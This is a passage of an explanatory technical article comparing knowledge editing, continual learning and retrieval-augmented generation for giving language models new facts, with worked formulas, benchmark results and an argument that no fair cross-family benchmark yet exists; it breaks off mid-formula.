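# Comparing knowledge editing, continual learning and retrieval in language models, and why no fair benchmark yet exists

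## Three ways to give a language model new facts

A large language model is a neural network trained on a very large collection of documents to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Training adjusts billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which come to hold information about the world, such as which city has the Space Needle or who runs which company. Knowledge editing, continual learning and retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) are three families of methods for correcting or extending that information after training has ended. Knowledge editing changes the model's answer about a specific fact while leaving other answers unchanged. Continual learning trains the model further on a sequence of new data while trying to limit forgetting. RAG searches an outside text collection for each question and adds what it finds to the prompt, the text that the model receives.

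### Why a trained model goes out of date

Developers typically train a language model once, on text up to a certain date, and its knowledge stops there. *Bring Your Own Knowledge* (Wang, Stoll and colleagues, 2025), a survey of ways to expand what models know, calls this date the cutoff. After release the weights stay fixed. A deployed model has no mechanism for updating itself, as the review *How Do Large Language Models Capture the Ever-changing World Knowledge?* (Zhang, Fang and colleagues, 2023) points out. Retraining from scratch would solve the problem, but it takes too much computing to repeat whenever the news changes. Training LLaMA, Meta's 2023 model, occupied 2,048 specialised processors for 21 days, according to *Aging with GRACE* (Hartvigsen, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues, 2022).

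In this section's example, an invented company called Acme replaces its chief executive, Ana Ruiz, with Tom Berg on 3 March. The base model (the model before any update) was trained on text up to the previous autumn, which named Ruiz as chief executive many times and never Berg. If a user asks in April who runs Acme, the model will answer "Ana Ruiz", probably with no sign of doubt. A good update changes that answer, and ideally any others that follow from it, without changing what the model says about Acme's products or the heads of other companies.

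### Parameter editing

Parameter editing writes the new fact into the model's weights. It first represents the fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. An update changes only the object, so (Acme, has chief executive, Ana Ruiz) becomes (Acme, has chief executive, Tom Berg). The method must then identify which weights produce the object when a prompt supplies the subject and the relation.

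Most large language models today are transformers, which represent each token as a vector (a list of numbers) called its hidden state and pass it through a stack of layers. Each layer adds to this vector in two steps. An attention step brings in information from earlier tokens, and a feed-forward step transforms each token's vector separately. The feed-forward step uses two matrices of weights. The first, together with a simple nonlinear function, turns the hidden state into a vector k. The second, W, turns k into the output v = Wk. *A Comprehensive Study of Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yao and colleagues, 2024) summarises a widely held view that this step acts as a memory, in which k is a key that encodes what the text is about and v is the value that the layer looks up. On this view, W stores many such pairs, so that WK ≈ V, where the columns of K are the keys and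 the columns of V are their values. The survey also reports the objection that neurons can show interpretable patterns without storing knowledge in any ordinary sense.

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran experiments to find where a model stores facts. They gave GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, 1,000 factual statements under three conditions. In the first, the model read the statement normally. In the second, they added noise to the tokens of the subject's name, which lowered the probability of the correct object by an average of 18.6 percentage points. In the third, they kept the noise but restored a single hidden state to its clean value. Restoring the state at layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. When they separated the two steps of a layer at that position, the feed-forward contribution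 peaked at 6.6 points and the attention contribution at 1.6. Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), therefore changes the matrix W of one middle layer and targets the last token of the subject's name.

ROME first computes a key for Acme. It feeds the model the word "Acme" after 50 short random openings and averages the vectors k that appear at the name's last token; the average is k∗. Next it looks for a value. By gradient descent, a search that repeatedly takes small steps in the direction that reduces an error, it finds a vector v∗ with the following property: if the layer output v∗ at that token, the model would complete "The chief executive of Acme is" with "Tom Berg". A second term in the search penalises changes in how the model completes "Acme is a", so that Acme goes on being a company of the same sort. No weight has changed up to this point. The last step replaces W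 with

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k∗)ᵀ, where Λ = (v∗ − Wk∗) / ((C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk∗).

Here Ŵ is the edited matrix. C = KKᵀ summarises how keys vary together in ordinary text, and ROME estimates it once from a sample of Wikipedia. C⁻¹ is the inverse of C, and the raised T turns a column into a row (or, for a matrix, swaps rows and columns). The vector Λ is the difference between the wanted value v∗ and the value W gives for k∗, divided by a single number. Multiplying Ŵ by k∗ cancels that number and gives exactly v∗, so the layer now outputs the new value for "Acme". For any other key k, the edit also adds an unwanted Λ times (C⁻¹k∗)ᵀk to the output. Of all the changes that store the new pair exactly, this one gives the smallest squared error on the old pairs. It is called "rank-one" because the change is a column times a row.

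Because the key belongs to the subject, an edit to Acme does not change what the layer stores under the key for Tom Berg. A prompt such as "Tom Berg is the chief executive of" produces Berg's key, so the reverse statement needs a separate edit.

MEMIT, from *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2022), stores thousands of facts at once and spreads the change over several layers, six in GPT-J. To store so many facts, it relaxes ROME's exact constraint to a least-squares fit over old and new pairs. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) describes this difference formally.

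*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) confines the weight change Δ to the null space of the protected keys K₀, so ΔK₀ = 0 and the layer's output for those keys, (W + Δ)K₀ = WK₀, stays the same. The protected keys come from a sample of 100,000 Wikipedia triples, and the method treats directions in which they barely vary as if they did not vary at all, so in practice the protection is approximate.

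### Memory-based editing

Memory-based editing leaves the original weights unchanged and stores edits in an added component that is used only for some inputs. Much of the design work goes into deciding which inputs should use it.

GRACE attaches a lookup table, or codebook, to one layer of the model. Each entry has a key, a value and a radius. The key is the hidden state for a whole question, whereas ROME's key represents a name. For the Acme edit, GRACE runs "Who is the chief executive of Acme?" through the model and saves the hidden state that reaches the chosen layer as the key. It then trains a value by gradient descent until the model answers "Tom Berg" when that value replaces the layer's normal output. Hartvigsen and colleagues used 100 steps in their experiments. After the edit, GRACE compares each incoming hidden state with the nearest key. If the distance is smaller than the radius,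 the stored value replaces the layer's output; otherwise, the model uses the layer's normal output. In text-generating models, the replacement happens only at the prompt's final token.

A wide radius applies the edit to rephrasings such as "Who runs Acme?", but may also apply it to "Who founded Acme?". GRACE starts every entry with the same radius and adjusts the radii as edits accumulate. When a new edit falls close to an existing key and has the same answer, GRACE expands the existing radius to cover it. When the answers differ, GRACE gives both keys a radius of half the distance between them.

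*WISE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) copies the matrix W of one fairly late feed-forward layer and stores edits by training only the copy, W′, called the side memory. It chooses between the two matrices by computing a score, ‖(W′ − W)k‖, which is the length of the difference between their outputs for an input k. It uses W′ if the score exceeds the smallest score among the edits made so far, and W otherwise. During training, an extra penalty pushes the scores of edits up and those of unrelated text down, so that a question about Acme's chief executive goes to the side memory and one about whales goes to the original matrix.

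Many edits in one side memory could still overwrite each other. WISE therefore divides the edits into groups, trains a random subset of the weights in a separate copy of the side memory for each group, and then merges the copies.

Wang, Dimitriadis and colleagues (2025), in *MEMOIR*, address the same problem by giving each edit its own small part of the memory. MEMOIR places a new matrix M, filled with zeros at the start, beside the original W. The layer's output becomes

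Wk + M(m ⊙ k),

where m is a mask, a vector of zeros and ones, and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The mask has few ones. Training on the Acme edit can therefore change only a few columns of M, and edits with different masks mostly leave each other's columns alone. MEMOIR derives the mask from the prompt: it averages k over the prompt's tokens, marks the largest entries and then moves the marks to new positions by a fixed random shuffle. Prompts with similar meanings tend to produce similar masks, while the shuffle steers changes away from the entries on which the model relies most.

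MEMOIR also saves the mask of every edit. For each new question, it finds the saved mask that overlaps most with the question's own mask. If the overlap reaches a threshold, the layer applies the saved mask to read the columns that hold the matching edit. Otherwise, M contributes nothing and the model answers from its original weights alone.

*Can We Edit Factual Knowledge by In-Context Learning?* (2023) describes in-context knowledge editing (IKE), which keeps its edits as plain text. IKE relies on in-context learning, which is large models' ability to learn a task from examples in the prompt. A prompt about Acme starts with worked examples about other people and companies, then states that Acme's chief executive is Tom Berg, and ends with the question. "Copy" examples follow a new fact with a question in the same words, while "update" examples use different words. "Retain" examples follow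 a new fact with an unrelated question and its old answer, to show the model that an edit should leave unrelated facts unchanged. IKE selects the examples by similarity search.

IKE works entirely through the prompt, so whether it counts as an editing method is open to dispute. *Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) distinguishes IKE from RAG by purpose: RAG supplements what the model knows, while IKE tries to overwrite particular facts and preserve the others.

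### Continual learning

Continual learning also changes the weights, but in a less targeted way. In its simplest form, further pretraining, developers continue training the model to predict the next token, using text from after the cutoff. For Acme, that text might include the press release of 3 March and the articles that followed it. Each time "Tom Berg" comes after words like "Acme's chief executive", gradient descent adjusts the weights slightly to make that continuation more probable. Developers don't specify a subject, relation or object, and nothing marks the press release as a correction of older articles. They can also fine-tune the model on questions with their answers, which makes the training text more like the questions users will ask.

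Wang, Stoll and colleagues describe research that separates unchanging, outdated and new knowledge. For example, the model should retain the year Acme was founded, drop Ruiz as its current head and learn that Berg now holds the post. Ordinary training does not distinguish between these kinds of knowledge. It changes weights that other answers also depend on, so earlier knowledge can degrade, an effect known as catastrophic forgetting. Much of the work in this family is on ways to limit this forgetting.

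LoRA (low-rank adaptation) keeps the original weight matrix W fixed and learns an addition to it, so that the layer computes with W + BA. B is a tall, narrow matrix with r columns, and A is a short, wide one with r rows, where r is the rank. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers, whereas B and A at rank 16 together hold about 131,000. Developers can keep this pair of matrices, called an adapter, separate, or they can add BA to W after training so that the model keeps its original size and shape. A low rank restricts the form of the change, but unlike GRACE's radius, it does not restrict which questions the change affects.

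Replay mixes old examples with the new ones, so that training reinforces earlier answers while adding new ones. The old examples may come from the original training text, if developers still have it, or from previous updates. In the second case, when Acme's news arrives in March, the model also retrains on some facts from January and February. *MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built on updates from clinical trials, runs a replay method called SEEKR with a store of at most 200 past examples. Regularisation estimates which weights matter most for earlier knowledge and penalises changes to them during training, and it needs no stored examples.

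Merging happens after training. A simple merge takes two versions of a model with the same structure and computes a weighted average of each pair of corresponding weights, (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, where θ₀ is a weight before the update, θ₁ is the same weight after it, and α is between 0 and 1. A larger α keeps more of the update and less of the earlier model. LoRA adapters can be merged in the same way. In one of their methods, Thede and colleagues update adapters batch by batch and merge them. In another, O-LoRA, they require each new adapter to point in directions at right angles to those of earlier ones, so that successive updates interfere less.

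### Retrieval

Retrieval-augmented generation stores the new fact in a collection of documents instead of the model's weights. Somebody adds the press release about Berg to the collection, and a program indexes the collection for fast search, usually after cutting long documents into passages. When a user asks a question, a retriever ranks the passages, the top k go into the prompt before the question (k is a count here, not a key), and the model reads both and answers. Thede and colleagues set k to 3 throughout, and their collection grows after each batch of updates.

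BM25, the standard method of keyword search, scores a passage by the words it shares with the question. The score is a sum over the question's words w:

score = Σ idf(w) · f(w)(a + 1) / (f(w) + a(1 − b + b·L/L̄)).

In this formula, f(w) is the number of times the word w occurs in the passage, L is the passage's length and L̄ is the average length in the collection. The factor idf(w) is larger for words that few passages contain, so "Acme" adds far more to the score than "who". The constants a and b control how quickly repetition stops adding to the score and how strongly length counts against a passage. BM25 finds rare names easily but doesn't match synonyms. For the question "Who runs Acme?", an article headlined "Acme appoints Tom Berg chief executive" scores only for the company's name, as does every other article about Acme.

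Dense search compares meanings instead. A second neural network, the encoder, turns the question and each passage into vectors called embeddings. The retriever then looks for the passages whose vectors have the highest cosine similarity to the question's, which means the smallest angle between them. For large collections, it uses an index that finds close neighbours without checking every vector. A suitable encoder will place "runs" near "chief executive", which helps with the Acme question, but it may also place a passage about another company's new head too close to the question. The choice of encoder therefore matters, and Thede and colleagues use one made for biomedical text.

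In agentic search, the language model writes its own search queries. In one version, the model writes a query, receives the top passages, and can then rewrite the query based on them and search a second time before it answers. In the Acme case, a first query, "Acme CEO", might return an old profile of Ruiz and a brief note that she is leaving. A second query, "Acme new chief executive March", is more likely to find the press release.

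None of this removes the old fact. The weights still make Ruiz the more likely answer, and last year's articles about her stay in the collection unless someone removes them, so they may take up some of the k places. To answer correctly, the model must receive the right passage in its prompt and follow it rather than the old articles or its weights.

ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit, GRACE, WISE, MEMOIR and LoRA require access to the model's internals. IKE and ordinary retrieval only require the ability to send the model text, so they also work with models that a company offers only through an online service.

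| Approach | What it changes | What it must be given | When it does its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameter editing (ROME, MEMIT, AlphaEdit) | Selected feed-forward matrices of the model | A subject, relation and new object; a sample of ordinary text | Once, at the update |
| Memory-based editing (GRACE, WISE, MEMOIR) | An added memory; the original weights stay fixed | A question and its new answer; for WISE, unrelated text as well | At the update, and again at each question to decide whether an edit applies |
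| In-context editing (IKE) | The prompt | The new fact as a sentence; worked examples | At each question |
| Continual learning (further pretraining, LoRA) | The model's weights, or small matrices added to them | New documents, or questions with answers; old examples if it uses replay | At the update, over many training steps |
| Retrieval (BM25, dense, agentic) | The document collection and the prompt | Documents that contain the new fact; a retriever | Indexing at the update, search at each question |

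## What a fair comparison would have to hold equal

In their 2023 review, Zhang and colleagues surveyed all three families and noted that "there is no quantitative comparison of methods of different categories". Researchers had tested methods mostly on synthetic data in specific settings, so a developer choosing between editing a model and giving it a search engine had no results that compared the two. Zhang and colleagues ran no experiments of their own, explaining that no unified benchmark covered the different categories, and left it to future work to "fairly compare" the methods.

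Some benchmarks already cover knowledge editing, continual learning and retrieval together. *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs* (Thede, Roth and colleagues, 2025) tested methods from all three families on WikiBigEdit, a benchmark built from changes to the public database Wikidata. It found that retrieval and continual fine-tuning could beat editing even on the criteria used to evaluate editing. *RAG or Learning?* (Liu, Cao and Li, 2026) covered the three families using dated real-world events. MedKIT covered them using clinical trials and found that retrieval helped only a little.

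In 2023, no study had compared knowledge editing, continual learning and retrieval. Some now have, but their comparisons aren't necessarily fair. In 2025, a month before WikiBigEdit appeared, Wang and colleagues came close to saying that no fair comparison existed when they called their own discussion of the methods "largely theoretical" because no benchmark allowed a proper one. Two studies disagree about how well retrieval works, which is a reason to take the claim seriously. Retrieval may really work better on Wikidata facts than on clinical trials, or the two studies may have set it different tasks.

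### Seven conditions

Suppose one method gets 80 of 100 questions about changed facts right and another gets 60 right. The gap is evidence about the methods only if nothing else could have produced it. A fair comparison therefore holds the seven things below equal or, where it can't, measures how much the differences affect the scores.

| Condition | In the Acme example | What can go wrong otherwise |
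|---|---|---|
| The same facts | Every method has to learn about Berg, and about the same other changes | One method gets easier facts, or facts the base model already knows |
| The same information about them | Every method starts from the press release, or every method starts from the bare statement that Berg is chief executive | One method has to find and interpret what another receives ready-made |
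| The same measures of success and damage | The same questions about Berg, Acme's products and the heads of other companies, with the same marking | A method looks good because the test leaves out what it does badly |
| The same sequence of updates | Acme's change arrives at the same point among the others, and the test follows after the same delay | A forgetful method looks reliable because few updates came after the one in the test |
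| The same base model | Every method starts from the same model, which still names Ruiz | A better model raises the score of whichever method happens to use it |
| Comparable tuning effort | Each method gets a similar search for good settings, on facts outside the test | A carefully tuned method beats a neglected one |
| Costs counted | The study reports computing at the update, computing at each question, and the work of preparing the input | A method buys accuracy with slow answers or with hours of unseen labour |

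### From the conditions to the claim

The argument that no fair comparison exists runs like this:

1. A study supports a ranking of the families only if it rules out other explanations for the gap between them.
2. Each of the seven conditions, when a study breaks it, supplies such an explanation, because the inequality can be large enough to change the ranking.
3. Every published study that covers all three families breaks at least one condition and does not measure the effect.
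4. So no published study supports a ranking of the families.

The conclusion follows from the premises, but each premise can be challenged. Requiring a study to rule out other explanations is ordinary experimental practice, but it assumes that the aim is to learn about methods, and a buyer may have a different aim.

Whether the inequalities are large enough to change a ranking has to be tested, and the answer probably differs from condition to condition. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) aimed to show that a benchmark's design affects its results. Its experiments varied the number of facts edited at once and tested general language understanding as well as the edits. They concern editing, so they can't establish that whole families of methods would change rank. However, when Thede and colleagues ran MedKIT with 98 daily batches of updates instead of 48 weekly ones,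 the relative ranking of the methods stayed the same, so that change to the sequence, at least, seems harmless.

A single counterexample would refute the premise that no published study compares these methods fairly, and MedKIT is a strong candidate. It tests every method on the same updates, in the same order, and on the same five base models. It also searches for good settings for each method and reports how long updates and answers take. Any objection to it has to be narrower, and the main one is that the methods may not have worked from the same information.

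Strict equality may be impossible for some pairs of methods, and if the standard required it anyway, the conclusion that no fair benchmark yet exists would be true but uninformative. ROME needs a triple and cannot take a press release as input. If a person extracts the triple first, ROME starts with a fact that retrieval still has to find. If retrieval receives the bare sentence about Berg instead, it becomes very similar to IKE. The standard therefore accepts a measured difference for such pairs. A study can run retrieval both ways and report both scores.

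Often, though, a little care is enough to make conditions equal. *Knowledge Editing through Chain-of-Thought* (2024) tests methods on LeKUBE, a benchmark of changes in the law. Some of the methods could use both the old and the new version of a law, so the researchers gave both versions to the others too.

### Where editing ends and retrieval begins

Ranking the families also requires agreement on which methods belong to each. IKE, which works through the prompt, is the clearest case of disagreement. The 2023 review defines knowledge editing as altering a model's parameters, so Zhang and colleagues file IKE under retrieval. They put GRACE, which stores answers in a codebook, under continual learning, and admit that some hybrid approaches would fit several branches. Wang and colleagues also file IKE under retrieval. In MedKIT, Thede and colleagues count both IKE and GRACE as editing, even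 though they describe IKE as retrieving demonstrations from past edits.

Some researchers draw the line between editing and retrieval to leave methods out. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) class GRACE and IKE as RAG rather than "true model editing" and exclude them. They test nine other methods with simple negated prompts. For example, after an edit that changes Danielle Darrieux's mother language from French to English, they ask the model to complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The edited models tend to answer "English", and performance on this kind of question collapsed for all nine methods. This is a serious result for those methods, but it leaves open whether a fact placed in the prompt would survive the same test, which someone choosing between the families would want to know.

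The exclusion is current practice. *From Backward Spreading to Forward Replay* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) and *Capacity Allocation at the Source* (November 2026) both repeat it, on the ground that these methods leave the model's parameters unchanged. Both papers cite GRACE twice, once among the retrieval-style methods and once among those with added memory, so the boundary is unclear even to people who rely on it. *Are We Evaluating the Edit Locality of LLM Model Editing Properly?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on parameter editing for a more practical reason, because the methods it studies share an explicit term that protects other knowledge, which makes them convenient for testing measures of locality. Wei Liu is the first author of three of these four papers, so they are weaker evidence of a general habit than their number suggests.

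A paper about how best to change weights can reasonably leave out methods that don't change them, but then it can't show whether a simpler approach would have done better. *Benchmarking and Rethinking Knowledge Editing for Large Language Models* (2025) counts in-context methods as editing and tests up to 100 edits in sequence. Most parameter-editing methods, including ROME, had scores that fell to near zero as the edits accumulated, and a simple prompt-based baseline called SCR beat all of them.

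Deciding which family a method belongs to also changes the family averages, sometimes by a lot. Adding a method with a gain of x to a family of n methods with an average gain of m moves the average by (x − m)/(n + 1). In MedKIT, IKE raised accuracy on the update questions by 50.8 percentage points, averaged over the five models. The two retrieval methods with published results for each model, BM25 and dense search, raised it by an average of 5.5 points. Moving IKE from editing to retrieval raises the retrieval average by (50.8 − 5.5)/3, or about 15 points. The average for editing, which has six members, falls by only about 4 points. Regrouping MedKIT's results in this way gives the following averages.

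| Which methods count as what | Editing, average gain (pp) | Retrieval, average gain (pp) |
|---|---|---|
| IKE and GRACE as editing (MedKIT's own grouping) | +30.3 | +5.5 |
| IKE as retrieval, GRACE as editing | +26.2 | +20.6 |
| IKE and GRACE as retrieval | +21.3 | +27.0 |
| IKE and GRACE as retrieval; only MEMIT and AlphaEdit as editing | +5.3 | +27.0 |

Editing leads by about 25 points in MedKIT's grouping and trails by about 22 in the strictest one, even though the models' answers are the same in both. The effect of regrouping also depends on the measure. On paraphrased questions, IKE gained nothing, so removing it from the editing family raises the family's average slightly, from 8.8 points to 10.7. The family averages also describe individual methods poorly. Within editing, the mean gain on the update questions ranges from about −10 points for AlphaEdit to +60 for MEMOIR. A study can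 avoid these problems by reporting each method separately and stating whether it changes the weights, an added memory or the prompt.

### Comparing systems and comparing mechanisms

Most of these requirements may not matter to a practitioner. A company that runs a customer assistant wants the right answer about Acme in April, so it will give each method whatever input suits it, tune the one it likes best and use what works. The unequal conditions are then part of what the company is choosing between, and forcing them to be equal could even mislead it. An editing method given raw press releases, or a search engine without its documents, will perform worse than anyone would accept in real use.

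A comparison of finished systems aims to find the best one for a given job. It needs to use the same facts, measures and sequence of updates for every system, and to count all the time and resources each one takes. Each system can use its own base model, form of input and tuning, as long as the count includes them. The count should also include what a system needs outside the model. *K-Edit* (2025) points out that software written for the original model can use a directly edited one with no other changes. MeLLo, a retrieval-based editing system, needs a database, repeated prompts and several lookups per question, which makes answers slower.

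A comparison of mechanisms instead measures what difference it makes to store a new fact in the weights, in an added memory or in a document, and it needs all seven conditions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an editing method starts from the triple about Berg and answers 90% of questions correctly, while retrieval starts from a large news archive and answers 60%. A company with exactly those inputs can act on the result, but it can't conclude that weights are a better place for facts than prompts, because the search may have failed. If retrieval reaches 95% when the press release is certain to be in the prompt (oracle retrieval), then search was the main problem, and a company with a better search engine should choose retrieval. Practitioners replace their models and retrievers fairly often, so results that still hold after such changes are useful to them too.

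*Towards Reliable, Generalizable, and Specific In-Context Knowledge Editing via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, which counts IKE as editing, tests whether an ordinary RAG retriever can do an editor's job. On the editing benchmark CounterFact, it compares RAG-RL, a retriever trained for open-domain question answering, with MO-IKE, the paper's own version of IKE, which learns which examples to put in the prompt. RAG-RL produced the new fact in 83% of cases, against 96% for MO-IKE. On neighbouring facts that should have stayed the same, RAG-RL scored 8% and MO-IKE 60%. These results are good evidence that RAG-RL is a poor editor without modification, but they prove little about the underlying mechanisms, because the researchers trained MO-IKE with a reward for preserving neighbouring facts and used RAG-RL as it was.

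## What kinds of new knowledge the benchmarks contain

The test of RAG-RL against MO-IKE used CounterFact, a collection of invented facts. Researchers usually compare editing with retrieval on invented facts, but they compare retrieval with continual learning on real news articles and Wikipedia pages. Combining these results to rank all three families breaks the first condition of a fair comparison, that every method has to learn the same facts. How much this matters depends on how the facts differ.

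### Three distinctions

A change can be real or invented. In the example, Acme announced Berg's appointment, newspapers reported it, and later articles about the company are consistent with it. An invented change might move Acme's headquarters from Ohio to Lisbon. Nobody reported that move, and existing text about Acme contradicts it. Researchers call invented changes counterfactual, and *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories* (2026) observes that most editing datasets consist of them. Their makers take a true triple and replace its object with a randomly chosen one.

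New knowledge can also come as a single fact, such as the triple (Acme, has chief executive, Tom Berg), or as a document, such as the press release of 3 March. The press release also gives Berg's previous job and Ruiz's plans, and a model has to work out from the word "outgoing" that Ruiz no longer runs the company.

Finally, a fact may replace an old answer or be entirely new. When Berg replaces Ruiz, the model has to stop giving an answer it learned from many documents. If Acme also opens its first research laboratory in March, the model has no old answer to replace when a user asks who leads it.

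Any combination of these is possible. *ManiEdit* (2026), for example, tests an editing method on UnKEBench, which consists of 1,000 invented texts, and on AKEW, which gives each update as a triple, as free text and as triples extracted from that text.

### Why editing research uses invented facts

zsRE, short for zero-shot relation extraction, began in 2017 as a set of questions and answers, and researchers later adapted it for editing. Meng and colleagues tested ROME on 10,000 zsRE records, each with a statement to insert, a paraphrase of it and an unrelated fact. Before any edit, GPT-2 XL already scored 22.2% on the statements it was supposed to learn. After editing, ROME scored 99.8% and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer 99.6%, so this measure hardly separated the two.

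Meng and colleagues built CounterFact as a harder test. Each of its 21,919 records replaces a true object with a false one that should start out less probable. For example, one edit changes Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine. An edit succeeds if the model then gives the false object a higher probability than the true one. But even before any edit, GPT-2 XL did this in 22.2% of cases (the match with the zsRE figure is a coincidence), and the larger GPT-J did so in 16.3%.

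Invented facts suit editing research because methods like ROME need only triples, and a program can generate thousands of them without anyone looking for news. The model also usually has an old answer, so a changed answer is good evidence that the edit worked. *Knowledge Updating?* (He, Song and Sun, 2025) adds that the same test can be used on models with different training cutoffs, because none of them was trained on the new "facts".

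Invented facts are poorly suited to testing retrieval, however, because they have no source documents. Researchers have to turn each triple into a sentence and store the sentences as a collection. Searching that collection is much easier than searching a news archive, where a query can return last year's profile of Ruiz instead of the press release about Berg.

Invented facts can also contradict other things that the model has learned. Zheng, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs*, give the example of an edit that moves the United Kingdom from Europe to Oceania, after which a question about the favourites for the 2028 European football championship has no sensible answer. To estimate how common the problem is, they counted the Wikipedia articles that mention both the subject and the original object of each edit. In CounterFact,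 10.16% of these pairs appeared together in at least 1,000 articles, as did 38.43% in MQuAKE-CF, an invented-fact benchmark of multi-step questions. After fine-tuning on edits to such well-documented pairs, Llama-3.1-8B answered only 17.86% of questions about related facts correctly. The contradictions that Zheng and colleagues blame can't be the whole explanation, because simple fine-tuning reached only 12.02% on their own benchmark of fictional future events, where such pairs are rare.

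The same dataset name can refer to true facts in one paper and invented facts in another. *EngramEdit* (2026) uses a version of zsRE in which the edit inserts the correct answer. He and colleagues describe zsRE as counterfactual, and in their version an edit assigns *Epaspidoceras*, a genus of extinct ammonites, to a family of moths. Their unedited models scored between 1.85% and 3.15%, far below the 22.2% of GPT-2 XL. Part of that gap may come from how the answers were scored. In *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors*, the unedited GPT-J scored 27.8% on zsRE when its answer was checked token by token, and 6.6% when it had to write the answer itself.

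### Editing against stored facts in the prompt

He and colleagues used invented facts to compare ten editing methods with Selective Contextual Reasoning (SCR), the prompt-based method that also did well in the tests of up to 100 edits described earlier. SCR stores each new fact as a sentence. For every question, a dense retriever finds the most similar sentences, and the language model picks the relevant one or replies that none is. If the model picks one, SCR adds it to the prompt with the question. Otherwise, the model answers from its weights.

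He et al. tested Llama-2-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B using 839 facts from the WikiData-counterfact dataset and 1,301 from zsRE. They applied the edits one at a time and tested the model after the last edit. The table gives selected results for Llama-3.1 on WikiData-counterfact, in per cent. Follow-on questions use another name for the subject, reverse the relation or require a further step of reasoning. For example, if an edit makes Leonardo DiCaprio a citizen of Syria, one follow-on question is what currency his country uses.

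| Method | Update accuracy | Paraphrases | Locality | Follow-on questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 0.1 | 0.1 | 100.0 | 7.9 |
| ROME | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.6 |
| AlphaEdit | 58.5 | 42.4 | 16.9 | 13.8 |
| GRACE | 95.4 | 0.1 | 98.4 | 8.0 |
| WISE | 1.9 | 2.4 | 88.7 | 6.4 |
| SCR | 92.4 | 83.6 | 98.0 | 35.3 |

SCR had the best average of the four measures in all six combinations of model and dataset. GRACE had the best update accuracy in all six, but never got more than 4% of the paraphrases right. With Llama-2 on WikiData-counterfact, SCR's update accuracy was only 52.3%, compared with 91.9% for GRACE. SCR therefore depends heavily on how well the model can choose and use a sentence.

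This is good evidence that a model uses an isolated fact more flexibly when the fact is in the prompt than when one of these ten methods has stored it. SCR and the ten methods received the same facts, but SCR's collection held one clean sentence per fact and nothing out of date. For Acme, the collection would contain the sentence "The chief executive of Acme is Tom Berg" and no article that mentions Ruiz.

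### Retrieval against continual learning on real text

*EvoWiki* (Tang, Cao and colleagues, 2024) sorts real facts about people by comparing versions of Wikidata and Wikipedia from September 2021, January 2024 and May 2024. Stable facts stayed the same throughout. Evolved facts were in the earliest version but later changed, such as who Acme's chief executive was. Uncharted facts appeared only after January 2024, the assumed cutoff. The benchmark has 10,264 questions, with roughly a third in each group.

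For retrieval, Tang and colleagues used BM25 and a dense retriever, and put the best 15 passages in the prompt. For continual learning, they trained the model further on the same Wikipedia pages, on questions and answers generated from them, or on both in either order. They also tested oracle retrieval, with a single Wikipedia sentence that contained the answer. These are the scores of Llama-3.1-8B on questions that need only one fact, in per cent:

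| Condition | Stable | Evolved | Uncharted |
|---|---|---|---|
| No update | 31.6 | 7.0 | 10.8 |
| Best continual learning | 38.6 | 10.3 | 17.3 |
| BM25 | 59.4 | 36.1 | 44.9 |
| Dense retrieval | 77.9 | 49.0 | 72.7 |
| Oracle retrieval | 86.9 | 75.2 | 83.5 |

Retrieval wins by a wide margin in every column, but much of its advantage has little to do with updating. Dense retrieval added 46 points on facts that had not changed (the stable column) and 42 on facts that had. A benchmark that doesn't separate the two kinds of fact would count help with facts the model had learned imperfectly as successful updating.

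Accuracy is also much lower for replaced ("evolved") facts than for new ("uncharted") ones. With dense retrieval, it was 49.0% for evolved facts and 72.7% for uncharted facts. When Tang and colleagues also accepted outdated answers, the score for evolved facts rose to 72.7%, so outdated answers account for nearly all of the gap. With oracle retrieval, they account for about 8 points. The effect is three times as large with the 15 passages from dense retrieval, so many of the outdated answers may come from the retrieved text, which can name former office-holders as well as current ones. Tang and colleagues put more emphasis on conflict between the retrieved text and what the model learned in training.

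On questions that combine several facts, continual learning scored higher than dense retrieval in all three groups. It led by 9 points on stable facts (28.8% against 19.4%) and by a point or less in the other two groups. On these stable-fact questions, retrieval did worse than the model without any documents, which scored 22.2%.

*Comparing Knowledge Injection Methods for LLMs in a Low-Resource Regime* (Abonizio, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) used much less text, with 117 news articles from 2023 and 2024 and 468 questions written by GPT-4o. The model was Llama-2-7B, whose training data ended in September 2022. The paper used news articles because real news often doesn't fit into triples, as with a headline about how Ukraine's advance into Russian territory might help it in future peace talks. It left out editing methods for the same reason.

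BM25 did almost as well as oracle retrieval when the best-matching article was in the prompt, but clearly worse with five short passages instead. Further pretraining on the articles alone helped only modestly. Adding rewritten versions of each article helped a lot, and with many versions in four styles, training did nearly as well as whole-article retrieval. Without the style that turned articles into questions and answers, training did only about as well as passage retrieval. Abonizio and colleagues acknowledge that the model may have trained on questions similar to those in the test, because GPT-4o wrote both the test questions and some of the training questions.

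BM25 had only 117 articles to search, so its near-perfect results might not carry over to a newspaper's archive. The study also found that retrieval lowered scores on seven general tests more than most of the training methods did. But it placed retrieved news before every question in those tests, even when the news was irrelevant, which SCR's relevance check is designed to prevent.

### Facts the model already knew

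A benchmark older than the model's cutoff partly measures what the model knew before the update. Suppose a model already knows a share p of the facts in a test. An update teaches it a share q of the others, and afterwards it still answers a share r of the known ones correctly. Its score is then

pr + (1 − p)q.

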